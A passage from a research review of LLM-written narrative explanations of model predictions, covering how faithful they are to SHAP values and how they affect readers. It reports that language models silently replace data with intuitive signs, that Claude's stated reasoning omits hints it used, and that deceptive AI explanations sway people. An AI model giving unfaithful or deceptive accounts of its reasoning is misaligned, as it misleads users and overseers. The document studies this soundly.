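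A story for the third change might read, "Lightning struck a tree. The tree fell on a power line. The lights went out." These are real events in order, and any reader will see a chain of causes, but the measure would treat this story the same way as the loan description.

Tests of continuity need their own controls. *Narrative Flattening* (2026), which compares stories by people and language models, measures how unevenly a text moves from topic to topic, then recalculates this after shuffling the sentences. Shuffling doesn't change the sentences' content, so any difference between the two results must come from their order. The paper also checks whether differences in length could explain the results. For the Continuous Structure Rate, useful controls would be an average over many shuffled orders and a set of numbered lists, whose order has nothing to do with narrative.

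Even measures that passed all these tests would assess only the text. Explingo Narratives ends its account of the loan with the claim that the credit amount tipped the prediction toward higher risk, but the forest had predicted good risk. Correcting that ending would take a few words and hardly change any of the seven scores.

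## Whether the story is true of the model

An explanation can score well for narrative form and still mislead the applicant about her loan, because the scores don't measure *faithfulness*, the degree to which an explanation is true of the model. *How good is my story?* (Ichmoukhamedov, Hinns and Martens, 2024) distinguishes faithfulness from *plausibility*, which is how convincing a user finds the explanation. A text based on SHAP values can be unfaithful because it misreports the values or because the values themselves misrepresent the model.

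### Four stories from the same numbers

Cedro and Martens had several systems explain the loan applicant's good rating from the same five SHAP values, where a positive value means the feature pushes the rating toward bad risk. The table shows which rating each feature favours, according to the SHAP values and to four texts by GPT-4.1.

| | Amount | Age | Housing | Duration | Sex | Clear matches |
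|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP values | Bad (+0.13) | Good (−0.12) | Good (−0.04) | Good (−0.03) | Good (−0.03) | |
| Explingo Zero-Shot | Bad | Bad | Bad | Bad | Bad | 1 of 5 |
| Explingo Narratives | Bad | Good | Bad | Bad | Unclear | 2 of 5 |
| XAIstories | Good | Bad | Bad | Good | None given | 1 of 5 |
| XAIstories Narratives | Bad | Bad | Bad | Bad | Good | 2 of 5 |

Some entries are judgement calls, because the XAIstories texts hedge nearly every effect with "might" or "could".

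The Explingo Zero-Shot text does not mention that the model rated the applicant a good risk. All five features count against her, so a reader would assume she got a bad rating. In the Explingo Narratives text, her age "slightly reduced the risk", although its effect was almost as large as the credit amount's. Her sex had "a small negative impact on the risk score", which could mean a lower risk or a worse rating.

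XAIstories turns the credit amount into a point in her favour and her age into a concern. It also says that the model relied more on financial and situational details than on "personal demographics". But age and sex together contribute −0.15, a larger effect than that of the credit amount. In the XAIstories Narratives text, four of the five features count against her. That leaves only her sex to explain the good rating, and its SHAP value is one of the two smallest.

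All four texts are wrong whichever outcome a plus sign stands for. The credit amount and age have opposite signs, so a faithful text has to say that they push the prediction in opposite directions, but Explingo Zero-Shot and XAIstories Narratives have them pushing in the same direction. Age, housing and duration share a sign, so they belong together, but Explingo Narratives and XAIstories split them up.

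The original Explingo does better, since its single sentence matches all five signs. But the sentence leaves out the fact that a higher predicted value means a worse risk, so the applicant still can't tell what helped her.

Ambiguous plus and minus signs may have caused some of the mistakes. The sample Explingo prompt that Cedro and Martens print is about house prices, where a plus means a higher price. "Good risk" and "bad risk" have no natural direction, so someone has to tell the language model which class the numbers refer to.

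Cedro and Martens's four writing rules shaped the two texts with "Narratives" in their names. The rules don't require the causes in a story to match the SHAP values, so a language model can satisfy all four with a well-connected story about the wrong causes.

### Claims about the world and claims about the model

Another source of error is the XAIstories rule that asks for a reason behind each feature's effect and for outside knowledge. For example, its sentence about the applicant's age combines three claims, and each needs different evidence:

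- She is "notably younger than most", which anyone can check against the other applicants.
- Youth may "raise concerns about limited credit history", which is a claim about lending in general.
- Her age counted against her with this model, which the SHAP value contradicts.

The claim about lending is reasonable, which makes the false claim about the model easier to believe. The same prompt also forbids the language model from including the SHAP values, so the reader has no number that would reveal the mistake.

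Lenders may have good reasons to worry about young borrowers even if this forest treats youth as an advantage. A bank would want to know if its model had learned such an unusual pattern, but a story that replaces the pattern with common sense hides it.

The same problem affects GraphXAIN, the earlier system by Cedro and Martens. In one example, a high-salary basketball player is a small forward, and according to the narrative, players in this position "often command higher salaries". In another, the model predicts a low salary for a different small forward, and the position is "less frequently associated with a high salary". But in a longer version of the explanation for this second player, small forward is "a common role in the positive salary class", meaning the high-salary group.

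A model could use the same position differently for two players, depending on their other features, but the statements about how the league pays small forwards are hard to reconcile. Anyone with the dataset, which covers 400 players from one season, could count how many small forwards earn more than the median.

The explanation tool behind GraphXAIN gives each feature an importance but no direction. For the first player, being a small forward has an importance of 0.599, which could mean that it raised or lowered his predicted salary. But GPT-4o was prompted to explain why each feature "contributed in a certain direction", so it had to supply the direction itself. In both examples, it described the player's position as supporting the predicted salary. The first narrative also leaves out the feature with the highest importance, the power forward–center position, at 0.615. That feature probably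 mattered because he doesn't play there, which is harder to fit into an explanation of why he earns so much.

### Checking rank, sign and value

Ichmoukhamedov and colleagues developed an automatic check for errors of this kind. One language model writes a narrative from a table of the four features with the largest SHAP values. A second one, GPT-4o, reads the narrative and extracts four items for each feature:

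- *Rank*: its place in the order of importance.
- *Sign*: whether it raised or lowered the score.
- *Value*: the applicant's or team's actual figure, if the narrative gives one.
- *Assumption*: any general reason the narrative offers for the effect.

Suppose a narrative about a football match includes the claim that a team's two goals did most to raise its chance of having the man of the match. The extracted items would be a rank of first, a positive sign, a value of 2, and an assumption such as "scoring goals is a key factor in a team's performance". A program then compares the rank, sign and value with the table. *Rank agreement*, *sign agreement* and *value agreement* are the shares of extracted ranks, signs and values that match. To avoid confusion over signs, the writer's prompt includes an instruction to describe every effect relative to the same outcome.

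By this method, the Explingo Zero-Shot text for the loan would have perfect rank agreement, since it presents the features in the right order, but its sign agreement would be only 1/5.

Ichmoukhamedov and colleagues first tested the extraction step. They gave the writer 60 tables with scrambled SHAP values, and the check flagged all 60 of the resulting narratives. They also wrote 60 narratives themselves from correct tables. The check flagged eight of these, seven of which contained mistakes or ambiguous wording.

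They then compared four language models on predictions about football, students and credit. The ranges come from four repeated runs:

| Writer | Rank agreement | Sign agreement | Value agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.90–0.98 | 0.98–0.99 | 0.96–0.99 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.88–0.91 | 0.98–0.99 | 0.98 |
| Mistral Large | 0.84–0.87 | 0.98–1.00 | 0.98–0.99 |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.82–0.83 | 0.96 | 0.99–1.00 |
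| People | 0.94–0.97 | 0.97–0.98 | 0.93–0.95 |

Rank agreement exaggerates ordering mistakes, because swapping two features counts as two errors. It also depends heavily on the instructions. It fell to between 0.64 and 0.80 with a brief prompt that included the same data but didn't emphasise rank and sign.

On the credit data alone, sign agreement was at least 0.98 for every model. It was far lower in the four loan texts, which a newer model wrote about a case from the same dataset. One case can't establish an error rate, but the contrast suggests that careful instructions can prevent most sign errors.

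### When the numbers defy common sense

In the most revealing experiment, Ichmoukhamedov and colleagues falsified the tables by reversing the order of the features and flipping every sign. A false table might imply, for example, that scoring goals reduces a team's chance of the award. Given the error rates on normal tables, a writer that followed the false tables would be expected to match about 4% of the original signs. The writers matched between 15% and 31%, depending on the model and the run. On the credit data, the averages ranged from 21% to 40%.

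The language models had apparently restored the more intuitive sign. On the student data, this happened most often with the number of classes a student had failed, where a positive effect is hard to justify. Ichmoukhamedov and colleagues suggest that the models relied on their own knowledge over the prompt.

The restored signs were correct in this experiment because the tables were false. In normal use, changing signs this way would hide a real but surprising effect. This may have happened with the loan applicant's age, since her youth counted in her favour in the forest's prediction but both XAIstories texts describe it as a concern.

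The assumptions are harder to check, because the SHAP table contains nothing to compare them with. Ichmoukhamedov and colleagues tried using perplexity, expecting it to be higher for unreasonable statements. "Exercise is unhealthy", for example, has almost three times the perplexity of "Exercise is healthy". When they rewrote 47 assumptions from the narratives by hand to make them less reasonable, perplexity rose for 42.

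The method failed on the narratives from the false tables. For two of the four models, the assumptions became *less* surprising on average. A language model that has to defend a strange claim gives a reason that sounds sensible instead of writing "exercise is unhealthy". Even a perfect test of reasonableness wouldn't show whether the story is true of the model, since a statement can be true of the world and play no part in the model's prediction.

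Similarity to human writing was not much help either. Ichmoukhamedov and colleagues scored how close each narrative was in meaning to a human-written one about the same case, with 1 meaning identical. The scores were around 0.92 or 0.93 and fell by at most about 0.01 when the tables were false. A narrative with the wrong causes uses mostly the same words as one with the right causes.

### Repairing a story with several agents

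The extraction check can also guide revisions. In *An Agentic Approach to Generating XAI-Narratives*, He and Martens put it inside a loop of cooperating language-model agents:

1. The *Narrator* writes a text about the four most important features, or starts from one that another model has written.
2. The *Faithful Evaluator* extracts each feature's rank, sign and value, and a simple program reports any mismatch with the SHAP table.
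3. An optional *Faithful Critic* turns each mismatch into an instruction, such as reversing an effect or moving a sentence. One version uses a language model and another uses fixed rules.
4. An optional *Coherence Agent* looks for awkward transitions and suggests edits.
5. The Narrator revises the text, and the loop begins again.

He and Martens tested the loop on 100 texts from five datasets, including the German Credit data. To leave room for improvement, they chose the weakest of four batches that a DeepSeek model had written. These are the results when Claude Sonnet 4.5 played every part:

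| Agents working with the Narrator | Unfaithful texts at the start | After two revisions |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluator | 30 | 3 |
| Evaluator and Critic (language model) | 30 | 9 |
| Evaluator and Critic (rules) | 30 | 8 |
| Evaluator, Critic (language model) and Coherence Agent | 30 | 28 |
| Evaluator, Critic (rules) and Coherence Agent | 30 | 25 |

Claude did best with the simplest feedback, which named the feature and the type of error but not the correction. Claude could look that up in the original prompt. A newer DeepSeek model needed more direction. It ended with 14 unfaithful texts without the Critic and 5 with it.

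Some of the remaining errors came from the Evaluator rather than the texts. If a text calls one effect "slight" and another "minor", the Evaluator may misjudge which is larger and report a mistake that isn't there. To reduce these errors, He and Martens had five different models extract the information and vote. This reduced Claude's best result from three unfaithful texts to one, but it made DeepSeek's results worse in several designs because the weaker models sometimes outvoted it.

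Other errors came from the writers' reluctance to report surprising effects. For one student, the SHAP table showed that a *lack* of family support had raised the predicted chance of passing, but the original text presented it as a disadvantage.

The Coherence Agent did the most harm. In one loan text, it recommended moving a sentence about the applicant's other instalment plans so that all the favourable factors would come together. This makes the story tidier, but the factors no longer appear in order of importance. With the language-model Critic and the Coherence Agent, Claude's rank accuracy fell from 0.905 to 0.860, while its sign accuracy rose from 0.958 to 0.980. The Evaluator usually infers a feature's rank from its position in the text, so a writer could avoid much of the loss in rank accuracy by stating the ranks outright.

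The Evaluator labels a text that passes the check "100% faithful to the SHAP table", but the check covers only each feature's rank, sign and value. Cedro and Martens's loan narrative would pass because it has all three right for every feature. The check would miss the narrative's invented sequence of steps because the extraction prompt has no entry for the order of steps or for links between features.

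### When the SHAP values mislead

Both checks also assume that the SHAP table is true of the model. Ichmoukhamedov and colleagues state this assumption openly and cite criticisms of SHAP. An invented example shows how it can fail. Suppose a model uses only age and housing and gives these scores for bad risk:

| | Rents | Owns |
|---|---|---|
| Aged 22 | 0.30 | 0.60 |
| Aged 45 | 0.40 | 0.30 |

If all four kinds of applicant are equally common, the average score is 0.40. For the 22-year-old renter, SHAP averages the effect of age over the two orders in which age and housing can be fixed. If age is fixed first, the expected score rises from 0.40 to 0.45. If housing is fixed first, the expected score is 0.35, and fixing age then lowers it to 0.30. The effects of +0.05 and −0.05 average to zero, so her age has a SHAP value of zero.

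If she were 45 and still rented, her score would rise from 0.30 to 0.40. Yet a text that said her age made no difference would agree with the SHAP table, which gives age a value of zero. That zero is a correct average, but it doesn't show what would have happened if she had been older, which is what she is likely to ask. A language model could report every value in the table accurately and still give her the wrong answer.

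### Testing the links directly

A more direct test skips the attribution. One extracts a causal claim from the story, changes the input or internal state that it mentions, runs the model again, and checks whether the output moves as the claim implies. Here is how this could work for the loan narrative:

| Claim | What to do | Result that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Her age pulls the score toward good risk | Replace 22 with a range of higher ages | The score for bad risk rises |
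| The effect of renting builds on the effect of her age | Switch between renting and owning at 22 and at 45 | Renting lowers the score more at 22 |
| The favourable features outweigh the credit amount | Give all four values typical of other applicants | The rating changes to bad risk |

For a language model, researchers can also change an internal state, as in Anthropic's test with Texas and California.

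The results depend on the replacement values. Changing an applicant's age to 30 may give a different score than changing it to 60, so a test with one value could support a claim that fails with another. Impossible combinations of features, and causes that can each produce the outcome alone, are problems here as they are for Shapley values.

The image version of XAIstories begins with an intervention. Martens and colleagues divide a misclassified picture into labelled parts, such as a person or a table, and blur each part in turn. If blurring a part changes the model's answer, they give that fact to GPT-4 and ask for a story. The claim that the part made a difference has then passed a direct test, but GPT-4's explanation of why it did is still untested. That explanation may suggest further tests. For example, if the story were that the model mistook a dog for a wolf because of the snow, one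 could put the same dog on grass and see whether the answer changes.

### Predicting what the model will do next

If an explanation is true of a model, it should help people predict the model's behaviour in other cases. Martens and colleagues included a small test of this in a survey on credit decisions. They asked members of the public to imagine that two of an applicant's features had increased or decreased, and to judge how this would affect the model's decision. Each person did this for two applicants, one explained with a story and the other with a SHAP plot. Across the survey's comprehension questions, people gave more correct answers with the stories.

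Asking how the model's prediction would change if an application were altered comes closer to testing faithfulness than asking whether a story is convincing. But a SHAP value compares the applicant's current value with the average over other cases, and doesn't show what a further increase in that value would do. To find the right answer, one has to run the model on the altered application.

*Do Models Explain Themselves?* (Chen, Zhong et al., 2024) applies a stricter test to language models. Suppose a model answers that eagles can fly and explains that all birds can fly. A reader would expect it to answer that penguins can fly too. If it correctly answers that they can't, its explanation didn't describe how it decides. Chen and colleagues generated many such follow-up questions and compared the models' answers with what people would expect from the explanations. Even GPT-4's explanations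 often led people to wrong predictions, and more plausible explanations were no more accurate.

Language models also generate explanations of their own reasoning, and these can be false in the same way. In 2025, Anthropic examined how Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59. One internal path estimated the rough size of the sum while another computed the last digit, and together they produced 95. When the researchers asked the model how it got the answer, its explanation gave the method taught in school: add 6 and 9, carry the 1, then add the tens. Reasoning that a model writes before it answers can also omit what influenced the answer. In another 2025 experiment, Anthropic added hints about the answers to its questions. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet used a hint, its written reasoning mentioned the hint only about a quarter of the time. The researchers could detect this because they had run the same questions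 with and without the hints. The same kind of test would show whether the loan applicant's age helped her.

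## What narrative explanations do to readers

A loan officer who reads an explanation may like it, understand the model better, follow the model's predictions more often, or make better loans. Researchers measure liking with ratings and understanding with questions that have known answers. They measure reliance by how often people follow the AI's prediction, whether it is right or wrong, and decision quality by how often people's own decisions are right. One outcome can improve without the others. For example, an officer who enjoys a fluent story and then approves every applicant the model recommends relies on the model more, but her decisions are no better than the model's.

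### Stories and essays

The broadest evidence that stories help readers comes from research outside AI. *Memory and comprehension of narrative versus expository texts* (Mar, Li and colleagues, 2021) combined 150 comparisons from 37 articles. In each comparison, people read or heard stories and expository texts, such as essays, and then took tests of memory or comprehension. The samples total 33,078 people, though about three-quarters of them come from a single study of a reading test. On average, people did better with stories by 0.55 standard deviations. The advantage was 0.72 for memory and 0.48 for comprehension, but the difference between the two could be due to chance.

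Stories and essays usually differ in subject as well as form. Researchers tried to keep the content the same in only eight of the studies. The average advantage in those eight was almost identical, at 0.57, but the 95% confidence interval ran from −0.13 to 1.27, so these studies alone can't rule out that form makes no difference. Less precise studies also tended to report larger effects, which may mean that some studies with disappointing results were never published. When Mar and colleagues checked the two outcomes separately, they found this pattern for memory but not for comprehension.

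Mar and colleagues expect stories to have an advantage because they resemble everyday life, deal with people whose goals conflict, and stir emotions. These reasons fit the loan narrative badly because it is about a model weighing five features. Mar and colleagues also warn against forcing all information into narrative form.

A story can be memorable without being true. *Narrative risks in science writing for the lay public* (Muurlink and McAllister, 2015) cites a 1969 experiment in which people remembered twice as many random words when the words formed part of a story. Muurlink and McAllister worry about "Just So" stories in popular science, which are easy to follow but untested. One example is a 1995 theory that menstruation evolved to signal that women were unavailable for sex, so that men could go hunting without fear of rivals at home. A comparison with other mammals suggests a duller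 explanation: humans have an unusually thick womb lining. A language model's guess about why a feature counted in a prediction can appeal to readers for the same reasons.

Cedro and Martens took their distinction between narrative and description from Michael Dahlstrom's work on science communication, which also includes this warning. *From the Task Boundaries of Narrative Text to Structural Anchoring* (Deng, Zou and colleagues, 2026) summarises his 2014 article as arguing that stories make science easier for non-experts to approach, and that the realism of individual cases makes stories more persuasive. *(Escaping) the paradox of scientific storytelling* (Dahlstrom and Scheufele, 2018) calls storytelling a format that is "agnostic to truth". Scientists compete with storytellers who needn't respect the evidence, and have no built-in advantage in telling a captivating story. According to the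 editorial *Confronting climate change in the age of denial*, Dahlstrom and Scheufele recommend telling stories about how scientists produce knowledge as well as what they found. For a credit model, that would mean telling applicants how the bank built and tested it.

### What people say about the texts

Most studies of narrative explanations for AI ask people for their opinion. The best-known figure comes from Martens and colleagues, who showed 66 members of the public stories about a model's predictions. In 93.2% of cases, people agreed that the story was a convincing interpretation of the prediction. They answered yes or no and had no other explanation to compare the story with, so the result is evidence that people rarely objected to the stories, but not that they would have preferred them to a plain list.

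A separate survey on misclassified pictures compared stories GPT-4 wrote with and without a key piece of evidence. In one picture, a model had mistaken a lighthouse for a missile, but it changed its answer when the researchers blurred a cloud. Each of 82 people wrote a two-line story about such mistakes and then compared it with one by GPT-4. When GPT-4 was told which part of the picture had changed the model's answer, 75.4% found its story at least as convincing as their own. When it wasn't told, 66.8% still did. In the lighthouse example, GPT-4 blamed the building's long, thin shape when it wasn't told about the cloud, and suggested that the cloud looked like a missile's trail when it was. Most people were satisfied even with stories that left out the most important evidence, so their approval is not a reliable sign that a story is true of the model.

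Experts responded less favorably. Only 14 of 36 data scientists (38.9%) felt the stories made them more confident that they understood a prediction. Five objected that the stories contained assumptions that might be incorrect.

Cedro and Martens surveyed 20 machine learning researchers and practitioners about GraphXAIN. Each saw the usual charts, a narrative, and a combination of the two, and rated them from 1 to 5. On average, they rated the charts 3.3 for being understandable and the narrative 4.3. The narrative also scored higher for satisfaction, convincingness and suitability for explaining predictions to others. Differences in trust, insight, confidence and willingness to use the method were not statistically significant. The combination scored higher than the charts on all eight questions. Cedro and Martens also print an XAI Description of one of the predictions and call it clearly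 less valuable than the narrative, but they didn't include it in the survey.

*Can AI Help Explain AI?* (Truss, Schmitt and Feuerriegel, 2026) is the largest recent study of this kind. The researchers showed 128 people explanation charts for seven decisions, with and without text written by a language model. On five-point scales, the text raised people's sense of understanding by 0.35 points and their trust by 0.26. People who had seen the fewest such charts before gained the most. The researchers registered their plan in advance, which makes the result more credible, but they did not test whether anyone understood the charts correctly.

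In these studies, the alternative to a narrative was a chart or no explanation at all. In *Leveraging Mental Models for Human-Centered Explanations* (2026), it was highlighted words. People judging explanations of why a system had flagged product reviews as fake strongly preferred sentences, which they described as coherent and persuasive. These comparisons show that people like prose explanations, but not whether they like the narrative form, because a plain list in sentences might have done just as well.

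*ContextualSHAP* (2025) comes closer to testing the effect of form. It compares a SHAP chart alone, the chart with a generic text, and the chart with a text adapted to the context. Lay readers found each version easier to understand than the one before. Readers who could already interpret SHAP charts saw little difference between the two texts and wanted them to be short. But the adapted text also contained different information, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of form either.

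Readers can also rate a narrative more highly without understanding it any better. *Scrollytelling as an Alternative Format for Privacy Policies* (2026) compared ordinary privacy policies with versions that unfold as a story while the reader scrolls. People enjoyed the story versions more and found them clearer, but they didn't answer questions about the policies more accurately or faster.

### What people understand

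Martens and colleagues' survey on credit decisions, which included the test of hypothetical changes to an application, measured understanding directly. Its 68 participants acted as bank employees and answered each of four kinds of question twice, once with a story and once with a SHAP plot.

| Question | Correct with story | Correct with plot |
|---|---|---|
| Which one-sentence summary best explains the rating? | 83.8% | 33.8% |
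| How would a change in two features affect the decision? | 64.7% | 48.5% |
| Which statement matches the explanation? | 67.6% | 61.7% |
| Would you grant the loan? (share who agreed with the model) | 44.1% | 44.1% |

The first two differences are statistically significant. This is the best evidence that stories help lay readers understand a prediction, but the comparison favours the stories in some ways. The prompt asked GPT-4 to end each story with a summary, so people who had to choose a summary had often just read one. Readers of a plot had to know what the colours and signs meant, which a description could have explained. Each question also concerned a different applicant, so some cases may have been easier.

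The last row shows reliance, which Martens and colleagues measured by counting how often people's decisions matched the model's. The stories helped people understand the model's reasons better but didn't change how often they made the same decision.

The survey also shows that people's impressions can be unreliable. 72.1% of participants preferred the stories for speed, but on average participants took 10.6% longer to answer with a story than with a plot, though this difference wasn't statistically significant.

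Better understanding may reduce trust. *Your Model Is Unfair, Are You Even Aware?* (2025) tested six kinds of explanation chart on seven loan recommendations from biased models. As far as the formats allowed, every chart showed the features in the same order and with the same contributions. Higher comprehension went with lower trust, which is how people should react to a biased model. This makes the rise in trust that Truss and colleagues measured hard to interpret, because more trust is an improvement only if the model is trustworthy.

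### Following the AI, right or wrong

Marusich, Kozuch Dhooghe and colleagues (2026) ran the most direct experiment on whether narratives lead to better decisions, reported in *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*. They recruited 320 people online. Half judged whether students would pass a course, and half judged whether people in census data earned more than a certain amount. Everyone made 20 decisions, each time with a table of facts about the person and a prediction by GPT-4o. One group got no explanation of the prediction, and the other three got one in a neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive style. After each decision, participants learned whether they had been right.

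The explanations did not significantly affect accuracy (F = 0.91, p = 0.44), but they did affect reliance (p = 0.03). People who read neutral explanations followed the AI significantly more often than people who saw only its predictions. The extremely persuasive texts had a weaker effect, perhaps because readers distrusted their exaggerated language. Those readers also took longer to decide, even though timing began only once the whole text was on the screen.

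More reliance on an AI that is usually right should improve decisions, and GPT-4o was right about 67% to 76% of the time. To find out why it didn't, Marusich and colleagues looked separately at correct and incorrect predictions. They had not planned this analysis in advance, so it is weaker evidence than the main results. Reliance on wrong predictions rose as much as reliance on right ones, and in some conditions more. With two possible answers, a person is right after following a correct prediction or rejecting a wrong one:

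share of correct decisions = a × R + (1 − a) × (1 − W)

Here *a* is the AI's accuracy, R is how often the person follows its correct predictions, and W is how often he or she follows its wrong ones. The following numbers are invented, with an AI that is right 70% of the time:

| | R | W | Overall reliance | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction alone | 85% | 60% | 77.5% | 71.5% |
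| Prediction with explanation | 88% | 67% | 81.7% | 71.5% |

The reader follows the AI more often but makes no better decisions overall, because each extra mistake cancels out an extra success. Measuring overall reliance can't detect this, so an experiment has to report separately how often readers follow the AI when it is right (R) and when it is wrong (W).

The experiment is a limited test of narrative explanations. It compares explanations with no explanation, so any kind of prose might have had the same effect. The prompts asked GPT-4o for a brief explanation and didn't require a story. GPT-4o also made the predictions itself, whereas an XAI Narrative describes the SHAP values of a separate model. Nobody checked whether the reasons GPT-4o gave were the ones that produced its predictions. The experiment does show that a fluent account of a prediction can make people follow the prediction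 more without making them better at spotting mistakes.

Doctors and other professionals can also trust narrative explanations too much. In *Fool Me Once?*, Kayser, Menzat and colleagues (2024) had 85 healthcare practitioners examine chest X-rays with help from an AI. Some of the AI's advice and explanations were wrong. Explanations in words led to significant over-reliance, meaning that the practitioners accepted advice they should have rejected. Adding saliency maps, which mark the parts of the image that influenced the AI, reduced the problem. A map may give readers something to check the words against. For a loan decision, SHAP values could serve the same purpose if the bank printed them beside the narrative and explained what their signs mean.

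*Quality Without Usefulness* reports a similar pattern with language models instead of human readers. The models had to judge forecasts of a household's electricity use, for example by estimating how far off a forecast was. They were correct 41.7% of the time with SHAP values and performance figures, and 39.2% of the time when they also had a well-written explanation. Across five such tasks, the explanations never improved accuracy. They raised the models' stated confidence in some tasks, but so did a control text with no useful content. When the input data were abnormal, the explanations seemed to make the models less likely to notice that a forecast was unreliable. People may react differently, so these results are best treated as effects to look for in human readers.

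### When the explanation is deliberately false

A person or a system can also use explanations to mislead. In *Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are more convincing* (2024), 1,192 people rated how much they believed true and false news headlines, before and after an AI gave its verdict. The researchers had GPT-3 complete sentences such as "This is false because...", sometimes about true headlines. Some participants saw only the wrong verdict and others saw it with a reason, which separates the effect of the reason from the effect of being told something false. Deceptive systems that explained themselves were more convincing than honest ones. Marusich and colleagues, citing the version published in 2025, add that deceptive explanations can persuade people more than no explanation does.

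The experiment used short reasons, not stories, so it can't show that narrative form makes deception easier. But an honest developer's software can also mislead readers, as with the two XAIstories texts that wrongly count age against the loan applicant. She can't tell from such a text whether anyone meant to mislead her.

### The same facts told in two ways

To isolate the effect of narrative form, an experiment has to give the same facts to one group as a story and to another as plain exposition. Deng and colleagues came closest to this in a study of causal graphs, which are diagrams with arrows showing which factors influence which others. The study used two graphs, one about private tutoring and test scores and the other about interest rates and the economy.

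For each graph, a program wrote a direct text and a story from the same list of facts. The direct text named the factors and stated how each affected the others. The story added a fictional character with a practical goal, a setting, and a series of changes that followed the graph's arrows. Both contained the same numbers and warnings, and their lengths differed by less than 10%. Deng and colleagues randomly assigned 240 people to one kind of text and asked each person six questions about cause and effect.

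| Outcome | Direct text | Story |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 87.9% | 91.5% |
| Sense of being in the situation (1–7) | 5.22 | 5.77 |
| Trust in the model (1–7) | 5.73 | 5.57 |
| Mental effort (1–7) | 4.94 | 4.88 |

The main analysis found no clear difference in accuracy (p = 0.572), but its estimate was very imprecise, partly because the questions were easy and 76.7% of people got all six right. A second analysis, which estimated the average effect across the whole group, found an advantage for the story (p = 0.042). The story clearly gave people a stronger sense of being in the situation. Trust was slightly lower with the story, but that difference could be due to chance.

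The story helped most with questions about total effects. For instance, tutoring affects test scores partly by changing how much students sleep, so holding sleep constant would remove part of tutoring's total effect. Readers of the story did about 9 percentage points better on these questions, but there were only two of them, so the result needs repeating. It is plausible, though, because readers must follow a chain of causes to answer correctly, and the story presented events in that order. A narrative based on SHAP values can't offer the same help because SHAP values contain no such chain.

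Even this experiment varied more than form. The story had characters and a setting that the direct text lacked, and the direct text used technical terms such as "common cause" more often. Deng and colleagues therefore present their results as a comparison of two complete texts.

They also let 24 other people switch freely between a graph, a direct text and a story. Twenty used the direct text to check details such as the direction of an effect. Nearly all used the story to understand an unfamiliar subject, or saw its value for that. One participant learned from the story why a large leaf area makes rice more likely to fall over. But seven found the characters and plot a hindrance. If people use explanations of AI predictions in the same way, many would be better off with both a narrative and a description than with either alone.

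*Explanation format does not matter; but explanations do* (2025) found that having an explanation mattered more than its form. The experiment gave people explanations as rules, pictures or ordinary language while they worked with Bayesian optimisation, a method in which AI software proposes which settings to try next. With all three, people found the task less mentally demanding and rated their own performance higher.

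No experiment seems to have compared an XAI Narrative with an XAI Description of the same prediction. The loan texts could be adapted for one. Researchers would first add the direction of each effect to the description and remove the invented sequence from the narrative, so that both texts made the same claims. A third text could be the description with a single "but" between the credit amount and the applicant's age. If readers of this version understood the prediction as well as readers of the narrative, the benefit would come from marking the contrast, not from telling a story. Half of the predictions should be wrong, so that the experiment could measure whether either text helps people notice errors.

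### Uses that accuracy doesn't capture

A defender of narratives can object that much of this evidence judges them by the wrong standard. The loan applicant wants to know what happened to her application, and perhaps to challenge the decision, not to predict whether she will repay. A narrative could help her even if it doesn't change a loan officer's accuracy.

*Leveraging Generative AI for Human Understanding* (Meske, Brenne and colleagues, 2025) develops this view by distinguishing *explainable AI*, which answers "How did the model arrive at this output?", from *explanatory AI*, which answers "Why does this make sense?" A loan officer might need feature attributions to satisfy a regulator and a more accessible explanation to talk to applicants. Meske and colleagues base their proposal on earlier theories, observations of and interviews with six nursing staff in Germany, and interviews with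 six AI experts. Nurses, for example, may want to learn the medical reasons for a recommendation as well as follow it. The research shows that people have such needs, but it doesn't test whether narratives meet them.

The best-supported benefit of narrative explanations so far is communication, although the support consists of opinions. In the survey by Martens and colleagues, 83.3% of data scientists said they were likely to use the stories to explain predictions to a general audience. One of them pointed out that correcting a story against the numbers is easier than writing one from scratch, which is a benefit if somebody does the checking.

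Learning is harder to judge. Explanatory AI prioritizes whether an explanation is plausible in its context over whether it matches the algorithm. This may suit a nurse who wants to learn about medicine, since she can check the explanation against a textbook. It suits the loan applicant less well, since she might learn something about lending but get a false idea of the model that rated her.

To contest a decision, a person needs an explanation that is true of the model. The applicant can't object to the use of her sex unless the text mentions it, and she will waste effort disputing a factor that didn't count. Deng and colleagues recommend that every story link to the facts and sources behind it, so that readers can challenge a particular claim. Researchers could also measure how well explanations help people contest decisions, using a survey like the one in *Your Model Is Unfair, Are You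 Even Aware?*, which asked people whether they perceived bias in the models. They could give one group the loan narrative and another the loan description, then count how many in each noticed that the applicant's sex had affected her rating.
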